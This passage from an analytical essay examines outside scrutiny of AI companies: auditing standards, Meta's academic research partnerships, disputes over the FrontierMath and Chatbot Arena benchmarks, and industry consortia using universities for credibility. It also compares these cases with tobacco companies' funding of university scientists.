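*Frontier AI Auditing* sets much more demanding criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use non-public information to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

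A company could keep its promise to the White House by hiring an auditor whose work falls below even the lowest of these levels. Brundage and colleagues would also require standard terms of engagement, so that companies could not seek out a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could discipline bad auditors.

People who sell audits have made a similar complaint. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a cybersecurity assessment firm, asks who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues for rules. Both would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but they are right that an auditor with low standards can undercut a careful one.

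This arrangement gives universities little role. A company that needs a signed contract by 31 December will find it easier to hire a commercial firm or a specialist evaluator. Professors could still advise the auditors or check any results that are published.

Other rules give companies less choice about whether to allow outside evaluation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, and that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using qualified external evaluators. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap in the law. The companies' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, has asked for less. Its *FMF Technical Report on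 Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms use such assessments "where appropriate" and lets the firms decide when that is.

### Academics inside Meta's research

Social media companies faced the problem of researcher access before AI companies did, and Meta's record is the best documented. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded its first large attempt, Social Science One, in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook. The plan looked promising. Charitable foundations would pay, academics would choose the research proposals, and Facebook would supply the data without a right to approve the results.

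The data was the weak point. Facebook did not release the main dataset until early 2020. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared on the platform, with random noise added to protect their privacy. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users because it could not infer their political leanings. People with no clear leaning may well read and share different things from committed partisans, so the omission could distort almost any conclusion about American politics.

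Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the dataset did not match figures that Facebook had published elsewhere. Facebook blamed a technical error, apologised and promised corrected data. There is no good evidence that it misled the researchers deliberately. But some of them had worked on the data for more than a year, and they could not inspect the original records. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook happened to have published the other figures.

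By then Meta had begun a more ambitious project on the effects of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election. It chose Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the academic team. Both led committees at Social Science One, and they picked 15 more academics, largely from the same network.

Meta gave the academics unusually generous terms. It paid for the research, but the academics took no pay from it. Academics and Meta's researchers designed the experiments together and registered their plans before they saw results. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could object on legal or privacy grounds, but it could not block a paper for being unflattering. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics worked with versions that did not identify users.

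The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people with the new feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The academics were more cautious, because changing people's feeds for three months cannot show how their earlier years on social media affected them.

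Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from inside as its independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote in *Science* that the academics had "independence by permission" and that the project should not be a model for others. Meta's employees knew what data existed and how the systems worked, while the academics often had to learn from them what they could ask for. This made the academics' right to publish whatever they found less useful.

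In a 2024 dispute over the feed experiment, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out that Facebook had introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of misleading content. The measures were in force during part of the experiment, but the paper on it did not mention them. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24% in that period.

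The measures matter because the experiment compared a newest-first feed with Facebook's normal one, which the measures had temporarily changed. The paper's finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed may therefore hold only for a few unusual weeks. The academics stood by their work and replied that they had already warned against applying the results to other conditions. Facebook had also announced some of the measures in 2020, so they were not completely secret. *Science* published the criticism and the reply and did not retract the paper. The problem probably arose because Facebook changed its product during the experiment, which the academics could not control, and not because of misconduct by anyone.

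Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a different problem, about statistics. A team that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance. If it tests 20 effects that do not exist, using the usual 5% threshold, one should look real on average. Careful researchers therefore adjust their results, as the election team did. Among people who left Facebook before the election, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. Before adjustment, the probability of a result at least that large by chance was 0.015, which is below the 5% threshold for significance. After adjustment, the figure was 0.076, which is above it.

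*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the significance threshold applied to the effect on Trump's vote with those in Meta's own studies of Facebook's benefits. One of Meta's studies accepted any p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improved well-being, and others used the usual 5% threshold to show that it raised voter turnout. The effect on Trump's vote would have counted as statistically significant under those thresholds.

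This is mainly a criticism of the looser studies, since the academics' adjustment was good practice. But a reader who compares the two kinds of study will see proven benefits and unproven harms, partly because the researchers used different standards of proof.

### Two disputed benchmarks

AI benchmarks have produced their own disputes, and in both of the best-known cases academics did much of the work.

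FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians, many of them at universities, contributed to it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed on the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many contributors had not known this, or that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

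Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that the group should have been more open. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI as a check.

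No one has shown that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but this was a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Those differences could explain the gap between the two scores. The mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to write a test for OpenAI. Some might have asked for more money or declined. They unknowingly supplied research labour to a company whose products the test would measure.

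The other dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a ranking that researchers at Berkeley started in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Chatbot Arena, a project started at Berkeley, rates AI models by asking users to vote between two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. Companies cited their models' rankings when they launched products, and in 2025 the project became a company, LMArena.

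In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues from the AI company Cohere and universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The study found that the Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each measured rating by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high, and the developer can advertise that rating. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. A developer with more of the data can tune its models to the kinds of questions that visitors ask.

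LMArena's staff replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, that the policy was public and that some of the study's figures were wrong. They also argued that choosing the version people like best is a normal way to improve a product. They have a point, because new votes after release will correct a lucky score, and the versions surely differed in quality. Cohere also had an interest in the study's findings, since its models competed in the same ranking.

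But the Llama 4 episode supports the critics. Meta had entered the Arena with a version of the model customised for conversation, which took second place. When the Arena later ranked the version the public could download, it came in around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules.

The Berkeley team designed the method and could publish what it liked, so it had more independence than most evaluators. But it still needed the companies to supply their newest models, and the companies wanted something in return. MLCommons avoids some of these problems by keeping AILuminate's official questions secret and limiting repeated tests.

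### A plan for university testing laboratories

Medicine is a useful comparison because hospitals have patient records that AI developers lack. An academic medical centre can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data, and the developer cannot cut off the centre's access to that data.

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include universities, hospitals and companies such as Microsoft and Google, tried to build on this. In January 2024 several of its leaders, writing in the medical journal *JAMA* with two federal health officials, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". Academic medical centres and similar bodies would run the laboratories, which would check medical AI for accuracy and bias across different groups of patients, sparing small hospitals the cost of tests they could not do themselves.

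The main objection was that the laboratories would not be neutral. Some large medical centres develop AI tools of their own or have partnerships with companies that do, so a start-up might have to submit its product to a competitor. In 2024 Republican members of Congress warned that the scheme could let established organisations control who entered the market. A scientific objection was that a tool that works well on patients at Duke may work badly in a rural clinic with older scanners, so approval from a distant laboratory cannot replace a local check.

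The coalition responded to the first complaint by drafting rules that would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest, but the plan still failed. The second Trump administration's health department distanced itself from the coalition, which turned to other work. In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The national network described in the *JAMA* article did not yet exist, and checking the tools still fell largely to the hospitals that bought them.

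## Do consortia use universities to gain credibility?

The AI Alliance clearly used universities to gain credibility at its launch, and critics have accused the Partnership on AI of doing the same. It is less clear how much credibility the companies gained. In survey experiments on food research, a university's name offset only about a quarter of the distrust that a company's involvement caused.

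Companies have good reason to want respected partners. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by AI companies, and even to government testing. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports another recent poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

A motive to borrow credibility from universities does not prove that consortia do so. How a consortium presents its academics is the easiest evidence to check but also the weakest, because every organisation promotes its best-known members. The academics' power over decisions matters, and so does whether their presence changes what the public or lawmakers believe, since a university adds no legitimacy if it doesn't affect anyone's opinion. The most useful evidence is a decision that goes against the member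 companies' interests, because a consortium that only wants to look independent has little reason to make one.

### The AI Alliance's launch and what followed

IBM and Meta named 31 partners in the opening lines of their 2023 announcement, ten of them universities, including Yale, Cornell and Berkeley. Universities also made up about a third of the whole membership, so the companies did not exaggerate the universities' share.

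Of the alliance's 18 founding universities, 17 supplied a supportive statement, usually from a president, provost, dean or other senior administrator. IIT Bombay's statement included a research task, building speech and language models for more languages. Most of the others were general praise for openness and responsibility. Dartmouth's provost endorsed the alliance but was still asking in 2024 what membership involved.

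The alliance's home page also advertised $80 billion in research and development, 100,000 staff and 400,000 students, according to Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners*. The student figure is about 22,000 per university, so it must cover whole student bodies, and hardly any of those students can have taken part in the alliance. Datanami's *The IBM Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) introduced the members under the heading "AI Street Cred".

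Universities also passed on the alliance's message. The University of Notre Dame's announcement repeated the alliance's line that it stood against "a closed, proprietary vision for the AI industry". People who work on AI safety disagree about whether open or closed models are safer, and Meta had a stake in the question because its strategy then rested on open models. The title of founding member was also used fairly loosely. In University at Buffalo's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024), an institute director calls the university a founding member, although it joined two months after the launch in a batch of 28.

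Universities have had little formal power in the AI Alliance. In June 2025 it became two non-profits, one for research and one for advocacy. ETH Zurich received one of six seats on the research board (AI Alliance, 2025). All four directors of the advocacy association came from companies (IBM, Meta, Aitomatic and ServiceNow). A steering committee of 20 member organisations, including some universities, continued to guide the projects.

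By late November 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page no longer listed a seat for ETH Zurich. The research board member with the closest academic ties was Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who also chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. Members of the alliance's advocacy association pay a fee and shape its policy positions.

However, academic members have done real work since the launch. The main example is Project Tapestry, whose partners train a shared model without sharing their data. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), Monash University in Australia and BharatGen, an Indian project led from IIT Bombay, took part in the first trials, which finished in September 2026. The sites exchanged only model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and merged them at intervals. When the researchers merged the weights half as often for the same total training, the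 result was about a third worse.

They also reported that extra training on material from a particular culture changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A body that cared only about appearances would have little reason to publish this failure.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a workshop in Paris where researchers from two founding universities, EPFL in Switzerland and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, presented their own models. Other recent projects in AI Alliance's *Blogs* include GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for AI that handles geographical data, and CUBE, a tool for reusing benchmarks. None of these projects tests whether IBM's or Meta's models are dangerous. Imperial College London had hoped for something closer to scrutiny. In its *Imperial joins international AI Alliance*, a professor says that community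 engagement is essential to making AI auditable.

The alliance's launch fits the idea that consortia use universities to gain credibility, but in its later work universities seem to have served more as a source of research labour. Most of the founding universities are hard to find in that work, which suggests that their membership consisted mainly of being listed as members.

### The dispute over the Partnership on AI

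In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict their products. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab, which belongs to the Partnership on AI. Voluntary principles and technical fixes for bias cost a company little, whereas a ban on facial recognition would reduce its sales. In Ochigame's account, universities made the cheaper options look respectable. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) makes a broader version of this charge, comparing the way technology companies fund academics to the way tobacco companies did.

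Ochigame's best-documented example concerns S.B. 10, a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. One colleague wrote in an email that the presence of MIT and other non-profits "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", because none of them had any power in the Partnership.

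The researchers urged the Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, to withdraw the lab from the Partnership. Ito privately agreed with part of their complaint, telling an investor that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed.

The investor had suggested that social media companies set up a self-regulator modelled on FINRA. Ito made his complaint in reply, and also said that industry groups did not represent civil society well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now plan a standards authority on the same model, and it will face the same objection unless it gives outsiders some say.

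Ochigame was on the losing side of this argument, and Ito did not respond to a request for comment. Still, much of the account rests on emails from the time. Non-profits held as many board seats as the companies, so the colleague's claim that they had no power is too strong, at least formally.

The Partnership's final statement acknowledged that many experts thought no one should be detained based on a score alone, without an individual hearing. By 2020 the Partnership opposed using algorithms for pretrial risk assessment, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). That position is close to what the Media Lab researchers had wanted. Ochigame had already pointed out that the concession was easy because none of the Partnership's major companies sold these tools.

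Facial recognition was a harder case because Amazon and Microsoft did sell it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had joined the Partnership about a year earlier, wanted governments to ban the technology where it enables mass surveillance. It had said in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

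Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also accepted that the Partnership's positions on bans would never match its own.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She noted that Facebook and Microsoft had joined a contest to detect deepfakes, and said work on fairness had influenced companies but would not name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

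The Partnership therefore opposed a technology that its biggest members did not sell and took no position on one that they did. This pattern fits Ochigame's account, but it also fits a sincere search for consensus. A body that speaks only when its members broadly agree will rarely oppose a product that some of them sell, however honest its staff are. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but under either one, the Partnership's silence on a product that its members sell is weak evidence that the product is acceptable.

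VentureBeat reported that the Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. This makes the universities' names more useful to the companies, because an academic who appears only on a membership list lends some credibility to every paper, including those they argued against.

In October 2025 the Partnership on AI created the SAIGE Council, made up of 13 experts, seven of them at universities such as Stanford, Princeton and Cambridge. According to the Partnership, the council is meant to ensure that the Partnership's work meets the highest standards of "independence and rigor". The council's subjects include the environmental effects of AI and the future of work, both uncomfortable topics for AI companies.

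The council's structure gives it little independence, however. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, chairs it, and the Partnership describes it as an internal adviser. One of the first members worked at OpenAI and another at Microsoft. Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* lists its tasks as advising on strategy, recommending actions and helping to develop a public roadmap, and mentions no power to block a decision. The council may well improve the Partnership's work, and it could show independence if the roadmap recommended something the companies opposed.

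### What a university's name does for public trust

People trust university scientists much more than company scientists. In a 2013 British survey, 66% of people said they trusted university scientists completely or a great deal, compared with 32% for industry scientists, according to *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks*. University researchers were also among the groups Americans trusted most to develop AI in a 2020 survey described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). The question is whether a company can gain some of this trust by working with a university.

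Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested how a research partnership's members affect how fair people expect it to be. They recruited American adults online and had 526 of them read about a planned study of the health effects of trans fats in food. They randomly assigned each person one of 15 combinations of partners, drawn from Kellogg's, Purdue University, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. Participants rated the partnership's expected fairness from 1 to 7 by responding to statements such as that it would hide important findings. A second experiment, with 627 people, asked about genetically modified grains instead.

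Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including Purdue raised it by 0.21 and 0.18, but neither increase was statistically significant. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, and both increases were statistically significant.

Besley and colleagues conclude that adding a university had no consistent effect, but that may be slightly too pessimistic. The two estimates for Purdue are almost the same, and pooling them gives a gain of about 0.19 points with a standard error of 0.08, which would be statistically significant. But this gain is only about a quarter of the drop caused by the company's presence.

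| Partners | Fairness rating, trans fats | Fairness rating, modified grains |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |

In both experiments, Purdue lost more credibility by partnering with Kellogg's than Kellogg's gained. Each average comes from only 30 to 42 people, so the size of each gap is uncertain. If the pattern holds for AI, a university that joins an industry-led consortium will lose more credibility than the companies gain.

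Besley and colleagues then asked another 222 people to comment on the trans fats partnership in their own words. When Kellogg's took part, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% when it did not. But 30% of those who read about a partnership with Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep the company in check. They seemed to have the most confidence in Purdue, so a university's name does reassure some people.

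Formal safeguards helped only a little. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, a follow-up with two larger experiments, tested open data, an independent advisory board and a rule keeping funders at arm's length. In the first experiment, with 1,263 people, the arm's-length rule raised the fairness rating by 0.42 points and the advisory board raised it by 0.28, while the company's presence lowered it by about one point. In the second, with 1,076 people, the advisory board made no clear difference, and several safeguards together did no better than one. The best-rated partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's scored 5.20, lower than the 5.51 for the worst-rated partnership between Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

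These results probably understate what AI companies can gain. The researchers excluded anyone who could not identify the partners, so every participant knew when Kellogg's was involved. Someone who reads about a report from the "Partnership on AI" may not know which companies founded it. Researchers have described something similar in the alcohol industry. One, quoted in *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, observed that industry bodies present themselves as non-profit scientific organisations or as brokers between public and private interests. A neutral name might protect a company's reputation better than a visible partnership with a university.

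The experiments were also about food and did not test lawmakers or journalists, whose opinions may matter more to AI companies than the public's. There seems to be no comparable experiment on an AI consortium.

### When a consortium earns its credibility

Academics who join these bodies can fairly say that staying out would leave the decisions to company engineers and lobbyists. The bail statement supports them a little, since the Partnership added the sentence about individual hearings after members criticised the draft. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* is more favourable to the Partnership than Ochigame is, and credits it with a framework for the responsible use of AI-generated media and with supplying evidence to the Federal Trade Commission and the OECD. The foundation has funded the Partnership, so it has some interest in the work looking successful.

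Members can also gain influence by being willing to leave, because the companies have less reason to listen to a member that has made clear it will stay whatever happens. Ochigame thought the Media Lab could afford to leave because its ethics programme had tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors. When Access Now left the Partnership, it drew public attention to the Partnership's failings but gave up whatever influence it had inside.

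The public may judge consortia more by what they decide than by who belongs to them. *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (2020) describes an experiment on imaginary advisory boards for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Varying the proportions of academic and industry scientists had no effect on how legitimate people found the boards, but people rated a board as more legitimate when it recommended stricter control of risks. A consortium might therefore gain more trust from one strict recommendation than from ten more universities. This is a weakness in public judgement, because a company-run body could recommend strict rules on something its members do not sell.

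To tell whether a consortium has earned its credibility or borrowed it from universities, an outsider would need to compare drafts with final texts about products the companies sell, and find changes that academics wanted and companies resisted. Consortia could make this possible by publishing their drafts with members' comments. The Partnership's bail statement is a rare case in which outsiders know something about what changed, largely because a graduate student wrote about it.

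## What did tobacco companies get from university scientists?

Tobacco companies got respectability from most of the university scientists they paid, and help with lawsuits from a few. The evidence is much better than for AI consortia because leaks and court cases exposed the companies' private files. The first large batch, from Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco, came through an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive's papers, according to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). The World Health Organization counted six million more documents that became public in 1998. Historians can therefore compare what the companies told the public about their research with what they told each other.

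### Why the companies founded a research committee

By 1953 several studies had found that lung cancer patients were far more likely than other people to be heavy smokers. That December, researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused skin cancer in mice. The same month, the heads of the large American tobacco companies met in New York with John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Scientists always have open questions, and a company that funds research can cite them as a reason to wait.

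On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It promised disinterested research into smoking and health, funded by a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. In *Inventing conflicts of interest*, Brandt (2012) argues that the companies used this research programme to create a scientific controversy, and that the programme depended on giving academics a conflict of interest.

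Kessler (2006), the judge's opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence against smoking before 1964 while publicly denying it. Judge Gladys Kessler rejected their lawyers' argument that the promises of 1954 were sincere and that the council had kept them for decades. Addison Yeaman, who was the council's chairman by 1977, had been general counsel of Brown & Williamson in 1963, when he wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug.

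### The advisory board and its grants

The committee's scientific advisory board was made up largely of academics. The companies' organisers had meant to hire a scientific director first, but could not find one quickly enough. They appointed the board instead, and it unanimously chose Clarence Cook Little.

Little was a former president of the University of Michigan, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a former head of what is now the American Cancer Society. As a geneticist, he had spent his career studying inherited causes of cancer. He was almost ideal for a company that wanted an honest scientist who would look beyond cigarettes, though according to the surviving account, the board chose him.

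That account comes from *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, the sworn testimony of the council's last scientific director. McAllister appeared as a witness for the companies after 21 years at the council, so he had reason to present it well. His figures, however, come mostly from its published annual reports:

| Council for Tobacco Research, 1954–1999 | |
|---|---|
| Ordinary grants | 1,335 |
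| Scientists who received them | About 1,200 |
| Universities and other institutions | About 300 |
| Spending on research, not adjusted for inflation | About $317 million |
| Resulting publications | At least 6,400 |

The process was much like a government funder's. Scientists sent in their own proposals, board members rated them, and the scientific director chose which to fund, usually following the ratings closely. Many of the results appeared in leading journals such as *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

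The board therefore had real power over the ordinary grants, more than the Partnership on AI gives its SAIGE Council over anything. But the companies also valued the board for the legitimacy it gave them, and one executive said so fairly plainly. In 1977 Robert Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, wrote to Yeaman to complain that because the council had begun to commission research under contract, the companies could no longer claim that independent doctors, scientists and educators had recommended every grant. Yeaman replied that the board reviewed contracts just as it reviewed grants.

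The contracts were the closest the council came to testing cigarettes themselves. Most of the money paid for experiments in which laboratory animals breathed cigarette smoke. Together, the 30 or so contracts cost about $15 million, or 5% of the council's research spending, and $12 million of that went to a single commercial laboratory. The board let its last contract expire in the early 1980s.

Another contractor, Freddy Homburger, exposed hamsters to smoke and found cancers of the larynx. He later testified that a council scientist and a lawyer pressed him to avoid the word "cancer" in his paper and warned he would otherwise get no more money. The board's minutes from October 1973 record its decision not to extend his contract but do not establish whether his findings were the reason. His case shows why a right to publish is weaker when the same funder decides on the next contract.

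### The projects that lawyers chose

The council also paid for "special projects", which did not go through the board's usual ratings. Lawyers for the companies recommended these projects and helped to run them, and company executives approved the spending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003). That document presents the government's side of the case, but Kessler's ruling also describes the projects as research that executives and lawyers directed. The lawyers also controlled "special accounts" outside the council.

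Lawyers helped choose which research the tobacco companies funded, because the companies faced lawsuits from sick smokers and needed experts who could tell a jury that other things might have caused the illness. In *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), Lisa Bero and colleagues examined the Brown & Williamson files and concluded that scientific merit played little part in the choice of projects. Alexander Spears, a research executive at Lorillard, had written in a 1974 memo that the companies had chosen their joint research for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation".

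Some academics knew to ask the council's lawyer for money instead of its scientific staff. In 1965 an associate professor at Yale's medical school wrote to the lawyer seeking funds to study data that suggested cancers were no worse in smokers than in non-smokers. The government listed the letter among the 148 acts of racketeering it alleged. The professor may have fully believed in the idea, as the letter is evidence of how research was funded and not much evidence about his honesty.

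The special projects used research labour to produce arguments and witnesses for the companies' defence, whereas academics in the AI consortia help write tests that engineers use. The projects also benefited from the council's good reputation, which the board and the ordinary grantees had earned.

From the 1970s the companies did something similar for second-hand smoke. In 1988 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had its own special projects. According to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, Philip Morris also planned regional teams of "independent" experts abroad, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers.

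### How sound research could help the companies

Most of the science the council paid for was probably sound, and many of the scientists thought smoking was deadly. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's 1989 grantees and published the results in the *American Journal of Public Health* (1991). Of the 77 who replied, more than 90% believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. Only about one in six said their funded research concerned the health effects of smoking. The others worked on subjects such as the basic biology of cells, which would matter to medicine regardless of the tobacco industry.

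In *Golden Holocaust* (2011), the historian Robert Proctor treats much of this work as a decoy. The funding drew attention to other causes of disease, such as genes, viruses, diet and pollution. Tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note in their account of "distraction science".

Asbestos is a good example because the danger is real. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared lung cancer deaths among American insulation workers with those among other men. Setting the death rate of men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos at 1, they found roughly these rates:

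| | Never smoked | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos work | 1 | 11 |
| Asbestos work | 5 | 53 |

Someone who reads only down the columns learns that asbestos multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about five. That is correct and important, but smoking multiplies the risk by about eleven, with or without asbestos, and far more people smoke than handle insulation. A company that funds and publicises only the asbestos research can mislead people about why they are getting cancer, even if every published number is correct.

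Good research also made the companies look responsible. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a separate R.J. Reynolds programme that spent $45 million on medical research. The research was excellent but had almost nothing to do with cigarettes. The programme's adviser was Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and its grantees included Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases.

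The drift of the council's grants towards basic biology does not prove that it was planned. The council's defenders can fairly reply that scientists chose their own topics. At a meeting in 1968, an official of the National Institutes of Health, which had no commercial interest in cigarettes, said that it also received few proposals directly about smoking and health. The companies' publicity is stronger evidence of a plan. In December 1965, nearly two years after the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, their trade association still called the matter an "open question" and promised more research.

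### The reviews of passive smoking

The clearest statistical evidence concerns second-hand smoke. For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews of existing research, published from 1980 to 1995, from two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings.

Two trained assessors graded each review's quality without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the articles. They and one of the researchers then sorted the conclusions into "harmful" and "not harmful". The researchers counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

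| Authors | Not harmful | Harmful | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-affiliated | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The odds that an affiliated author would find no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For other authors they were 10 to 65, or 0.15, which gives an odds ratio of about 94. The ratio was 88.4 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, none of which predicted the conclusion.

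Reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were about seven times as likely as other reviews to conclude that passive smoking was harmless (94% versus 13%). BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion, but 88 is an odds ratio. It is also very uncertain because only two affiliated reviews found harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, though even 16 would be a very large effect.

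The study's design cannot show why the two groups differed. The money may have changed some authors' minds, or the companies may have sought out people who already doubted the evidence. Including conference papers may have widened the gap, since a company that sponsors a conference can invite sceptics. Some people may have written several of the reviews, in which case there were fewer independent opinions than articles. The study may also have understated the gap, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, and some of the ten "unaffiliated" authors who found no harm may have had ties that nobody knew about.

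The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. Even so, a reader at the time who judged the question by counting reviews would have thought experts were seriously divided. Three in four of the reassuring reviews came from people with ties to the industry.

### What ended the council, and what followed

Lawsuits ended the arrangement. The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement with most of the American states required the companies to dissolve the council, the Tobacco Institute (their trade association) and the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had broken the racketeering law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* permanently bars them from "reconstituting the form or function" of the three bodies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is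 Guilty of Conspiracy*, Kessler blamed an earlier appeal ruling for the otherwise light penalties.

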